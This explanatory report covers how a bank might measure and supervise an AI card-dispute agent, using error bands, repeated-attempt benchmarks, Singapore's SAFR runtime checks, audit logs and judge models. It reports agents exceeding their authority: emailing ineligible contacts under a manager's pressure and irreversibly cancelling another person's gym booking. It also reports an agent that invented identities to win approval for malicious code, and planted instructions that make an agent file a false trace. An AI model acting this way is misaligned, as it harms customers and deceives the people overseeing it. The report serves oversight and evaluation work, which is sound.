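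The second row counts each case with one or more serious errors as a single failure. *Bank-World* uses a similar all-or-nothing approach, awarding full credit only if the agent passes every scored requirement that applies. If a case has five requirements and the agent meets each 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all five in only about 95% of cases. A bank that set its band by looking at the requirements one at a time would therefore restrict an agent it had expected to pass.

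The rows should not be averaged into one score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes 12 metrics for agents and combines most of them into an overall figure, but leaves safety out. Its safety score is one minus the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of violations, where the worst violations have a severity of one. An agent that causes catastrophic harm in 1% of tasks and none in the rest therefore scores 0.99, which looks excellent. The paper treats any worsening in safety as a breach of a hard limit. The first row of the table is also a hard limit, because polite letters cannot compensate for paying a stranger.

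### Tolerating errors that the law forbids

At a 1% rate, the agent would make 20 serious errors a day, or 7,300 a year, and the bank would let it keep running. Some of those errors would be unlawful. Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. This duty applies to every such payment, so the bank could not justify wrongly refusing a fraud victim's refund by saying that the error was within tolerance. A critic could fairly object that a bank that sets a written tolerance is planning to break the law at that rate.

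The case for a tolerance is that a rule that stopped the agent after one mistake would keep it switched off, since even an agent that wrongly refused one customer in 1,000 would do so twice a day. Staff would then handle the disputes and make mistakes of their own. Safety engineers also set targets above zero for events that nobody considers acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which guides how much protection designers build in.

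Most of the conflict goes away if the band governs only what happens to the agent. The bank still has to refund every customer it finds was wrongly refused, even on days when the overall rate is 0.5%. At a 1% rate, though, reviewers who see a tenth of the cases would find only about two of the day's 20 serious errors. The bank would have good reason to believe it had wronged another 18 customers, but it wouldn't know who they were. It can reduce that number by searching the remaining cases for the same fault and by making refusals easy to contest, which is another reason to treat a refusal letter that gives no reason as a serious error.

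A tolerance is also much easier to defend for scattered mistakes than for a fault with a known cause. Suppose the agent refuses every claim written in Welsh, and these make up 0.5% of claims. The overall error rate could stay below 1% indefinitely, but if the bank knows about the pattern and leaves it in place, it is choosing to refuse those customers. The bank should correct the fault at once, even if the error rate is within tolerance.

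Duties differ in how much room they leave for error. The FCA judges conduct under the Consumer Duty by what it could reasonably expect of a prudent firm, so one badly worded letter is not necessarily a breach. The duty to refund unauthorised payments is stricter, and the bank could give those disputes their own row with a lower limit on errors. Participants at the Turing workshop similarly described zero tolerance for some risks and a low appetite for others. Panellists there thought that the amount of testing should depend on the worst case, and that in some settings "even 5% errors can be huge".

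### How many clean cases support a claim

An agent may make serious errors even if reviewers check *n* cases and find none. If its true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bank can set this probability to 0.05 and solve for *p* to get the 95% upper bound on the error rate. At any higher rate, reviewers would have less than a 5% chance of finding no serious errors. The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

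With 300 clean cases, the bank can claim that the agent's serious error rate is under 1%. One day of 200 clean reviews supports only a claim of under 1.5%. To claim a rate under 0.1%, the bank would need 3,000 clean cases, or 15 days of reviews at that rate.

Each error in the sample increases the number of cases the bank needs to support the same claim of "under 1%". With one error the bound is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*, so the bank would need roughly 475 or 630 cases. A day with two serious errors in 200 cases falls in the acceptable band because the observed rate is exactly 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 3.1%, which is in the range for restriction. Conversely, an agent whose true rate is 1% would by chance show three or more serious errors on about one day in three, and the bank would investigate a system that was performing as agreed.

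The bank therefore has to decide whether its bands apply to the observed rate or to the upper bound. The observed rate is more practical for daily decisions about an agent already in use, because it lets the agent continue until there is evidence against it. If the bands apply to the upper bound, the bank needs evidence that the agent is good enough. This stricter test makes sense before launch or before the bank raises the £200 limit, when waiting a few more days for evidence does little harm.

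The rule of three also depends on how the bank chose the cases. If 300 customers dispute tickets from the same collapsed seller, reviewers may be checking one decision 300 times. If reviewers pick the short files, the result applies only to short files. The count should start again when the bank changes the agent. Errors that reviewers miss will make the error rate look lower than it was.

Small groups take much longer to measure. If four of the cases reviewed each day involve customers with signs of vulnerability, the bank would need 75 days to collect 300 such cases. It could instead have staff review extra cases from that group, as long as it kept them out of the random sample used for the overall rate.

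The bank can adopt zero tolerance for payments to strangers from the first day, but even checking every case cannot prove that the failure rate is zero. After a year of 730,000 clean cases, the upper bound on that rate is about four in a million, which still allows about three misdirected payments in the following year. In general, a clean period cannot rule out an average of about three failures per period of the same length.

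### Success on repeated attempts

An error rate across many different cases doesn't show whether the agent would decide the same case the same way twice. Researchers test this by giving an agent the same task repeatedly and counting it as reliable only if every attempt succeeds. Even an agent with a 95% chance of success on each independent attempt has only about a 66% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

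*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure for agents that have to follow a company's policy. The benchmark, developed at the customer-service software company Sierra, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change orders or bookings and consult a written policy. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct result and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

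Yao and colleagues called the measure pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. To estimate it for one task, the tester runs *n* attempts, counts the *c* that succeed, and divides the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from the *c* successes by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. Suppose the correct result for the £30 taxi claim is a refund, and the agent grants it in seven of ten runs. The estimate for two attempts is 21/45, or 47%, and for three it is 35/120, or 29%. Programmers often use pass@k instead, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. That suits code, where a test can pick out the version that works, but it does not suit a bank's decisions on claims, because the customer receives only one decision.

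GPT-4o succeeded at about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. It was much higher because GPT-4o could do some tasks almost every time and others almost never. A similar gap appears in newer tests, including CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which scores in-car assistants.

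| Benchmark and model | One attempt | All attempts | All attempts if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, GPT-4o (2024) | 61% | 25% of eight-attempt runs | 2% |
| τ-Knowledge banking, GPT-5.2 (March 2026) | 25.5% | 9.3% of four-attempt runs | 0.4% |
| CAR-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 67% | 58% of three-attempt runs | 30% |

The banking row comes from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the successor closest to the card-dispute agent. It has 97 tasks set at a fictional financial company, including transaction disputes and replacement cards. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and an average task needs about 19 documents and more than nine tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but given the policy and her transaction history, the agent should cancel it. The best system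 completed 25.52% of tasks on one attempt, and no system completed more than 13.40% on all four attempts. Even when agents were given the right documents, the best score was 39.69%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, put the best single-attempt score at 37.4% in May 2026. By 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* showed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests, so differences in set-up may explain some of the rise. Its page shows no scores for repeated attempts. On the older airline, retail and telecoms tasks, Sierra says leading models routinely exceed 80% on a single attempt.

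The developers designed the banking tasks to be difficult, while many real disputes are routine, so a bank's agent wouldn't necessarily mishandle half its disputes. The scores can also be too high. Yao and colleagues pointed out that an agent could process a return without first getting the customer confirmation that the policy required and still leave the database in the correct state. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a later version, τ²-bench, in which success also depends on written statements about what should have happened.

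Each customer usually submits a dispute once, so the single-attempt success rate determines how many customers the bank wrongs. The repeated success rate still matters because it helps show whether failures are concentrated in particular kinds of case or occur at random. If the agent always fails on disputes in foreign currencies, the bank can send those to staff, but if it fails on one taxi claim in ten for no visible reason, the bank can't identify which claims to send.

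The bank should read consistency alongside the error rate, because an agent can be consistently wrong. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always wrongly refuses the taxi claim scores 1, the same as one that always grants it, while an agent that succeeds seven times in ten scores 0.16. Consistency and the error rate also don't always improve together. Across 15 models on two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in overall reliability.

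### The competent employee as a yardstick

The bank can use the performance of the people who used to settle disputes as the starting point for the bands. Participants at the Turing workshop suggested comparing agents with a baseline such as human performance. If old quality checks show that clerks made serious errors in 2% of cases, an agent with a 1% rate would halve the number of customers harmed, and rejecting it because it was imperfect would leave more customers worse off.

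Comparing AI agents to employees has become contentious because people use the comparison for different purposes. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, argue that firms should adapt the way they govern employees to cover AI agents. They say that delegating work to AI does not reduce a company's legal obligations, and that firms should distinguish the systems an agent can access from the authority it has. For instance, the card-dispute agent can technically refund £200 in any open case but has authority to do so only when the evidence supports the claim. If an agent exceeds its authority, the firm could restrict its permissions, retrain it, suspend it or retire it, much as it might discipline an employee.

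The Financial Stability Board (FSB) moved the other way when it dropped the "synthetic employees" line, as CNA reported. In its replacement wording, the FSB warns against expecting an agent to interpret its goals as a person would. Chandrasekhar and colleagues focus mainly on authority, supervision and consequences, and they add technical safeguards and tests in which people try to manipulate the agent. The two positions can be reconciled, because a bank can give an agent a supervisor and a written limit on its authority without assuming that the agent understands either.

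The analogy doesn't hold for discipline. Suspending a clerk for careless work may make her colleagues more careful. Suspending an agent protects customers while it is off, but it will behave the same way when it returns unless someone has changed it.

Comparing an agent with an employee has further limits as a measure of performance. A clerk who can handle "cancel my subscription" can be trusted with "end my plan", so a manager wouldn't test both. Rabanser and colleagues use this pair to illustrate why agents need tests with reworded requests. An agent's errors may also be distributed differently. Clerks differ in their habits, so a customer refused by one might have succeeded with another, but an agent with a 1% error rate could make nearly all its errors on customers who write short claims. It would then make fewer errors than the clerks on average but treat that group worse than any clerk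 had.

The human figure may also be unreliable. Many firms have never measured their clerks' errors as carefully as they now measure their agents', and workshop participants noted that human evaluators often disagree unless they have detailed instructions. For a fair comparison, the bank would give clerks and the agent the same disputes and have reviewers score the results without knowing who produced them.

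The bank should therefore treat the clerks' error rate as the worst result it will accept. It can then add requirements it never needed to write down for people, such as reaching the same decision when a customer rewords her claim. It should also tighten the bands if the agent proves much better than the clerks. If the agent's serious error rate has settled at 0.3%, a limit of 1% would let that rate triple before anyone had to investigate.

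## Checking single actions before they take effect

Under the behaviour standard, one refund to a stranger's account stops the card-dispute agent, but by then the money has left the bank. The bank can prevent some of these errors with a pre-execution check. After the agent decides on an action, separate software holds the action, compares it with the bank's rules, and lets it through, blocks it or passes it to a person.

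A pre-execution check can go further than access control by requiring evidence that the bank owes the customer the refund. Access control alone would let the agent pay up to £200 to any customer with an open dispute.

### The Singapore white paper

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a design for this kind of check on 3 July 2026 in a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" means when software acts, rather than when people design or test it. MAS wrote the paper with eight companies, which PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

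In *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, a blog post for a company that sells software for monitoring traffic between systems, Boksic (2026) reports that the paper describes three weaknesses in existing controls. Banks check models before launch and audit them afterwards, but nobody checks each action as it happens. When a system does refer something to a person, it often just sends an email or a dashboard alert, with no deadline and no record for auditors. Institutions have also built their safeguards separately, so one firm's controls don't work with another's.

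SAFR is not supervisory guidance, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it neither sets supervisory expectations nor anticipates the content of future guidance. Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because MAS's earlier voluntary frameworks came to shape its conversations with firms. That is plausible, but a bank's obligations are more likely to come from MAS's separate guidelines on AI risk. MAS confirmed to parliament on 5 August that those guidelines cover agents, and it was finalising them as principles rather than fixed technical rules.

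### From proposal to outcome

In SAFR, the record of a proposed action is a "governance envelope". It sets out what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. One field gives the type, scope and details of the action, such as the amount of a payment. Another, the action trace, lists the tool calls the agent has made, the data it has retrieved and the checks it has performed.

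Four components handle the envelope. The agent identity component first confirms that the proposal comes from a registered agent. The controls repository holds the institution's rules, which come from regulation, internal policy, product rules and users' own instructions. Some rules give a definite answer, such as whether a payment exceeds a limit, while others give an estimate, such as whether the evidence is good enough. The disposition engine applies the relevant rules and selects an outcome, and the audit log records the decision.

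The engine can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or "observe" it, which means letting it proceed but flagging it for monitoring. Observing suits doubts too mild to justify keeping a customer waiting, but it doesn't prevent harm. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a simpler scheme from the AI company Anthropic, in which each action is always allowed, needs approval or is blocked.

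According to Boksic, the engine's strictness should depend on how easily someone could reverse the action, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is.

Fintech News Singapore reports two ways to install the check. An institution can build the agent to produce an envelope before each action, or put a gateway between an existing agent and other systems to intercept the agent's requests. A gateway is probably easier to add to an agent bought from a supplier. But a request to pay £180 doesn't contain the reason for the payment, so the bank would still have to get that from the agent.

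### A £180 refund

Suppose a customer reports that a £180 jacket never arrived. The agent reads her claim, finds that the shop has not responded, and proposes a refund. The bank's rule for such claims allows an automatic refund of up to £200 if the shop has not produced proof of delivery within ten days. The table shows the facts the software checks before it applies the rule. The rule and figures, like the rest of the example, are invented.

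| Fact to check | Source | Finding | Outcome if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal comes from the approved agent | Agent register | It does | Deny |
| The dispute is open and unpaid | Dispute and payment records | It is | Deny |
| The refund is no more than the disputed payment | Transaction record | Both are £180 | Deny |
| The refund is within the agent's £200 limit | Controls repository | It is | Escalate |
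| The money will return to the account it came from | Transaction record | It will | Deny |
| The merchant has not proved delivery within ten days | Merchant's case file | No reply | Escalate |
| The customer has had fewer than three refunds in 90 days | Payment records | She has had one | Observe |

The refund passes every check, so the software pays it. The approval should cover only a payment of £180 to that account, so that the agent can't use it to make a different payment. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the agent and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account.

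The bank then logs the envelope, the limits on the agent's authority, the rules applied, the outcome and the grounds for it, and the time each stage took. SAFR requires the log to be append-only, so that staff can add entries but not edit them, and tamper-evident, so that any alteration shows. One way to make alterations show is to give each entry a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry then breaks the chain of codes. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft design for auditing agents, uses a cryptographically chained log.

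If the shop had sent a signed delivery receipt, the software would have escalated the refund to a reviewer, who would need the receipt, the agent's reasons and a deadline. For a payment the customer says she never authorised, the deadline would have to fall within the legal time limit for refunds.

SAFR's engine evaluates only the actions the institution has put in scope. If the bank included payments alone, letters refusing a refund would go out unchecked. The bank should include these letters too, because software could hold any that lack a reason or instructions for contesting the decision. Such a check would have stopped the one-sentence letters on the first day.

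### Which actions should wait for a person

A value limit is the easiest approval rule to write, but it can send the wrong cases to staff. The £200 limit delays an undisputed £250 refund, while a £180 refund with contradictory evidence goes through without review unless another rule flags it.

Rules based on the counterparty (the person or business on the other side of a transaction) can catch some small but suspicious payments. The bank might require approval if a merchant has an unusual number of disputes or if a customer changed her account details yesterday. The PYMNTS article on finance chiefs also describes an emerging rule that nobody should be able to request, approve and execute the same payment. Under that rule, the card-dispute agent must not be able to edit the rulebook or approve its own escalated cases.

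Reversibility matters even when no money moves. SC Media reports that a man in Melbourne asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and could not restore it. A value limit would not have stopped this, but a rule requiring approval for irreversible actions could have. For the bank, a refund is hard to recover once the customer has spent it. The bank can easily reverse a wrongful refusal, but a late refund may not help a customer who has already missed a rent payment.

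Chia Der Jiun, who heads MAS, said in November that agents with more discretion and impact need stronger controls, according to The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. But each added approval rule takes up staff time. If the bank's rules escalate 5% of the 2,000 daily disputes and each review takes 12 minutes, the reviews take 20 staff hours a day, or about three people. At 20%, they take 80 hours, or about 11 people, and many customers wait longer. The Paypers, a payments news site, also says that too much human review undermines the gains from automation, while too little creates accountability risks.

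### What the trials reported

Companies have applied SAFR in three areas. In payments and treasury operations, agents carried out routine transactions within preset limits. In wealth management, they reviewed documents and wrote structured assessments for compliance checks. In client work, they produced client insights and drafted material for staff to use, within approved limits on content. Fintech News Singapore lists case studies from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore.

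Neither Fintech News Singapore nor Rajah & Tann Asia gives an error rate or a referral rate for any of these trials. Rajah & Tann Asia mentions more efficient payments and faster, more consistent compliance review, but gives no figures. The trials are therefore evidence that firms can fit the design to different kinds of work, but not yet that it prevents many errors or that it does so without sending staff more cases than they can handle. For outsiders to judge that, a firm would need to publish how many bad actions the check let through and how many good ones it held up.

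Outsiders may soon be able to measure some of this. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* that MAS had released a working open-source version of SAFR for firms to experiment with. MAS is also planning a "know your agent" protocol that would give banks information about a customer's agent, including whom it represents and what authority it has. The US banks that found outside agents using customers' passwords had no such information. In a planned trial of corporate treasury agents, the company will set its agent's mandate and the bank will set the controls on each instruction, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*.

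### Harm that builds up across permitted actions

A check on one refund can miss harm that comes from many refunds together. Suppose 20 fraudsters each make two false claims for £180 jackets. None of them reaches three refunds in 90 days, so the software pays all 40 claims without a flag and the bank loses £7,200.

The bank can add running totals to its rules, and SAFR includes exposure limits among its ordinary controls. Each total only catches the kind of accumulation that someone thought to track. A cap on refunds involving one merchant would catch the fraudsters if they all named the same shop, but could miss them if they named ten.

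An agent can harm customers without increasing any total. Suppose 1,000 of the day's disputes come with long, confident claims and 1,000 with short ones, and the bank owes refunds to 700 customers in each group. The agent refunds 800 of the first group and 600 of the second. It pays 1,400 refunds, the same number the bank owes, but wrongly refuses at least 100 customers who wrote short claims. The pre-execution check would let through each decision that looked borderline, so the bank would still need the comparison between groups that the Consumer Duty requires.

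### Reasons that may be false

The check also depends on the information in the envelope being accurate. If the agent reports that the shop never replied and the software accepts this, the customer gets her £180 even if the shop's file contains a signed receipt. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that an attacker could cause this kind of error deliberately, by planting instructions in material the agent reads so that it submits a false but internally consistent trace. A fraudster might hide an instruction in his claim to record that the shop has not replied.

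In tests, agents have also fabricated grounds for approval. SC Media reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 evaluation runs of agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve the code. These were stress tests that caused no real-world harm, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a bank's agent would do something similar. The tests do show that a bank shouldn't treat an agent's account of its own work as proof.

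The best defence is for the software to get the facts directly from the bank's records, as in the table. Boksic also suggests comparing the agent's trace with an independent record of the requests it made. His company sells such records, but the suggestion is sound, because the bank could then confirm that the agent had opened the merchant's file, though not that it had understood it.

Some facts have no independent record. When the man with the forgotten £60 subscription says he never agreed to it, the bank may have only the merchant's word to check his statement against. The software can confirm that the agent gave a permitted reason for the refund, but someone still has to judge whether the reason is true. A tamper-evident log doesn't help with this, because it shows only whether the recorded reason was later changed.

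### Rules nobody wrote

Software can apply only the rules people have given it. Suppose the customer with the missing jacket mentions in her letter that the shop has already sent her a £180 voucher. Because the bank's records show no earlier refund and nobody wrote a rule about vouchers, the proposed refund passes every check in the table, and she receives compensation twice.

Charltons Quantum compares SAFR's check to "four-eyes approval", in which a second person must agree to an action. The comparison overstates the check, because a second person might notice the voucher and ask about it even if no policy mentioned vouchers.

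Blocking everything that the rules don't expressly permit would solve part of the problem. The gym's booking software had no check to prevent one member from cancelling another's place. If the assistant's mandate had covered only its user's bookings, a check against that mandate would have blocked the cancellation anyway. This approach works well for kinds of action that nobody anticipated, but less well for unexpected circumstances within a permitted kind of action, such as a refund to someone who holds a voucher.

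Escalating unusual cases can also help, but the bank first needs a record of what is normal. Even then, the jacket claim might not stand out, because its amount, merchant and evidence all look ordinary.

### Denials and escalations as evidence

The audit log contains errors that never reached a customer, and the bank needs to count them when it evaluates the agent. Suppose the agent proposes a serious error in 40 of its 2,000 daily cases, and the check stops 25 of them. The remaining 15 are 0.75% of cases, which is within the 1% limit for continuing. But the agent proposes serious errors in 2% of cases, and customers would experience that rate if someone relaxed a rule or the check failed. The bank should therefore track proposed errors separately from errors that take effect.

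Staff decisions on escalated cases provide evidence about both the agent and the rules. If staff approve 98 of every 100 refunds escalated under one rule, the rule may be too broad, or staff may be approving them without looking closely. If they reject half, the agent probably has a fault. The bank should record which version of each rule applied, because a jump from 100 escalations a day to 160 could come from a stricter rule rather than a worse agent.

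Escalated and flagged cases can't replace the 200 random reviews, because the rules select only cases that look doubtful. The voucher case would be neither escalated nor flagged. A reviewer could find it in the random sample by examining the whole trajectory, including the customer's letter, and the bank could then add the missing rule.

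## Scoring completed work

Scoring completed cases starts with the records. The bank's reviewers can discover that a customer received compensation twice for her jacket only if the bank kept the letter in which she mentioned the voucher. Staged tests cannot replace records of real work, because AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Once it has the records, the bank must decide which cases to examine, who or what will score them, and how far to trust the results.

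### What to record

The log should let a reviewer reconstruct what information the agent had, what it did and what happened to the customer. The table lists the records needed to do this for the card-dispute agent, each with a fault it could reveal.

| Record | What the bank keeps | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The claim, letters and merchant's evidence | The agent overlooked the voucher |
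| Versions | The model, instructions, tools and bank rules in force | An edit removed the reasons from refusal letters |
| Tool calls | Each request, its details, the response and the time | The agent paid without opening the merchant's evidence |
| Data read | Every record and field the agent opened | The agent read a salary history to settle a taxi fare |
| Approvals | Who approved the action, when, and what they saw | A reviewer approved a refund without seeing the delivery receipt |
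| Outcome | The payment, the letter and any later complaint or reversal | The bank refused a customer who later won her appeal |

The bank should keep a copy of the inputs as they were when the agent read them. If a shop uploads a delivery receipt two days after the refund, a reviewer who opens the live file will see evidence the agent didn't have when it decided, and may score a sound refund as an error.

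A model's name is not enough to identify a version of an agent. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises teams to also record the instructions, the tool definitions and the software that coordinates the agent's steps, because teams change all of these between releases. The advice also applies to the dispute agent, which has the same parts as a coding agent. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue of risks from an open-source foundation for finance, warns that the same input can produce different output even when the model version is fixed. The bank needs to keep the agent's original output because running the case again may not reproduce it.

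The agent itself writes the action trace in the pre-execution check, so the bank should log each request in the system that answered it. The bank can also limit the sensitive data in the log. For the taxi dispute, it could record that the agent opened the salary field but leave the salary out of the log.

### Correct emails to the wrong people

An agent's searches can reveal a fault that doesn't show in its finished work. Voroshilov's *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (September 2026) describes an experiment with a simulated Hong Kong asset management firm that had 38 staff and 415 invented contact records. An agent built on the model deepseek-chat had to email quarterly performance figures only to existing clients who counted as professional investors and had consented to direct marketing. Only 14 contacts met all three conditions. Each time the agent reported that it had finished, a simulated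 manager complained that the email had reached too few people. The manager sent up to six of these complaints but never gave permission to contact anyone else.

Voroshilov ran the agent 15 times with the three conditions in its instructions. In another 15 runs, the agent was told only that it helped the team with client communications and quarterly reporting. It emailed ineligible people in four runs with the conditions and 13 without them, and in the worst run it emailed 220 people.

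Two figures in the paper's abstract differ from its detailed results. The abstract gives two runs instead of four, and two appears to be the count after three messages from the manager rather than six. The abstract also says 94% of recipients lacked demonstrable consent, but the paper's count for the worst run is 131 of 220, or 60%. The 94% figure fits the share who failed at least one of the three conditions.

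Each email gave an accurate return and an accurate comparison with a benchmark. Voroshilov argues that a compliance officer who read the emails one by one would have found nothing to object to, because the agent's breach was in sending them to people outside the audience the firm had authorised. This is true if the officer sees only the text, but one who also checked each address against the firm's client records could have caught many of the 206 ineligible recipients.

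A check of sent emails would have missed the widened searches that led to no email. In all 15 runs with the conditions stated, the agent made at least one search that dropped a condition, and these searches returned up to 213 ineligible contacts. A firm that counted only completed breaches would have found them in 27% of those runs, but its search logs would have recorded the agent going beyond its authorised audience in every run. Under the card-dispute standard's rule on unrelated records, such a search would count as an error even if no email followed.

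Faulty data, rather than the agent, caused some of the bad emails. In ten runs without pressure from the manager, the agent searched correctly but still emailed between one and five people whose eligibility the firm could not have shown, because duplicate records contradicted each other. Voroshilov scored these emails separately as data faults. The bank should do the same, since new instructions for the agent won't correct errors in a contact list.

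The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it happens in real firms. The difference between four and 13 runs out of 15 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one model, one task and one fictional firm. Voroshilov wrote the manager's messages, scored the runs alone and has a commercial interest in advising on AI governance. A repeat with GPT-4o consisted of two runs that ended at a step limit, though the agent widened its searches in both. The condition the agent dropped also varied with the contact list, so a firm couldn't use another firm's results to tell which of its own rules were most at risk.

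### Output review under the Hong Kong circular

Voroshilov's criticism of output review concerns a circular that Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission issued on 12 November 2024, with immediate effect. Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) describes the circular as guidance on how licensed firms can meet their regulatory obligations when they use generative AI language models.

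According to Freshfields' *Hong Kong financial regulators issue rules on the use of AI*, the circular is strictest about high-risk uses, which cover investment recommendations, advice and research. For these uses, firms must continuously monitor the accuracy of the output, and a person must review every output before anyone acts on it. Linklaters' *Key implications of Hong Kong's new SFC circular on GenAI language models* adds that firms must validate the model, test its output robustly and comply with notification requirements. A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* says that the regulator encourages firms to discuss plans for these uses with it early. According to Voroshilov, firms must also tell users that they are dealing with AI.

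Voroshilov thinks human review works well for catching an invented figure or an unsuitable recommendation but cannot catch harm that lies outside the output. A firm could comply with the requirement and reasonably believe its agent was under control while the agent wrote to people it had no right to contact. Voroshilov calls the requirement incomplete rather than wrong, which seems fair. The circular does require more than output review in some cases. Freshfields notes that firms that develop or customise a model themselves must test it end to end and monitor its performance continuously. A firm could interpret that monitoring broadly enough to include an agent's searches.

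Voroshilov also claims that the simulated firm would not have complied with the circular even if every recipient had consented. The claim is doubtful because it depends on the emails being a high-risk use, and a message that reports past performance is not obviously a recommendation, advice or research.

### Rules, judge models and specialists

The bank can score its records with fixed rules, judge models or human specialists. A judge model is an AI model that scores another system's work against written criteria.

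| Scorer | Coverage | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Every case, but only events that someone has defined | Almost nothing per case | Misses any fault that no rule describes |
| Judge model | Every case, including questions that require reading | Seconds of computing per case, plus human-scored cases to check it against | Misses some errors and flags some sound cases |
| Human specialist | A sample | About 12 minutes per case at the invented bank | Scores close cases differently from other specialists |

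At 12 minutes each, the 200 daily reviews take 40 staff hours. Reviewing all 2,000 cases would take 400 hours, the work of about 55 people. Longer trajectories take more time to review. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate computers over hundreds of steps, reports that many researchers have turned to judge models because of the cost of human evaluation.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, compared rules with judge models on 400 trajectories from a simulated refund desk. In 100, a script followed the desk's procedure correctly. Mohammadi made the other 300 by inserting one fault into a correct trajectory, such as a refund without an eligibility check, so the right verdict was certain for each. Eight fixed rules caught 200 of the 300 faults and raised no false alarms. They missed all 100 faults of the two types that no rule covered, including invented promises to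 customers. A judge model told to check each step caught 257 faults, also without a false alarm. It took about ten seconds per case, so one workstation could score the bank's 2,000 daily cases in about six hours.

Rules should handle every check they can perform exactly, such as comparing the account numbers on a refund. Jarmak points out that using a model for such checks adds cost and another source of error but no information. The bank needs a judge model or a specialist to decide whether a letter's stated reason matches the evidence, and it needs specialists to check the judge model.

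Specialists' scores need checking too. Jarmak recommends that experts score the same cases independently, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the criteria until they score consistently. The share of matching scores is a poor measure of consistency when nearly every case passes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

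In Jarmak's example, two raters agree on 90% of cases, but because each passes 90% of cases, they would agree on 82% by chance alone. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Raw agreement is even more misleading when errors are rare. Two bank reviewers who each failed 1% of cases at random would agree on 98% of them.

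### How reliable judges are on trajectories

A judge that receives only the customer's request and the agent's reply can appear to catch faults it cannot detect. Mohammadi tested one on four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty cases, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct versions just as often because the text it received was identical. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on correct versions from the rate on faulty ones. The bank could run this test by inserting faults into copies of its own correct cases.

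When the same model received every step and instructions to check them, it caught all 200 of these faults, but it mostly failed to check the reply and missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. For example, the judge worked through the steps and passed a case in which the agent told the customer, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the record mentioned a subscription. The bank might therefore use a separate judge to compare letters with the evidence, though Mohammadi did not test that arrangement.

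Inserted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. Mohammadi had a model handle 60 cases, and the rules and an outcome check identified 13 as faulty. The step-checking judge flagged only six of those. The same model acted as agent and judge, which may have made its errors harder to detect. A smaller judge model flagged 397 of the original 400 trajectories, so it caught nearly every fault but could not tell good work from bad.

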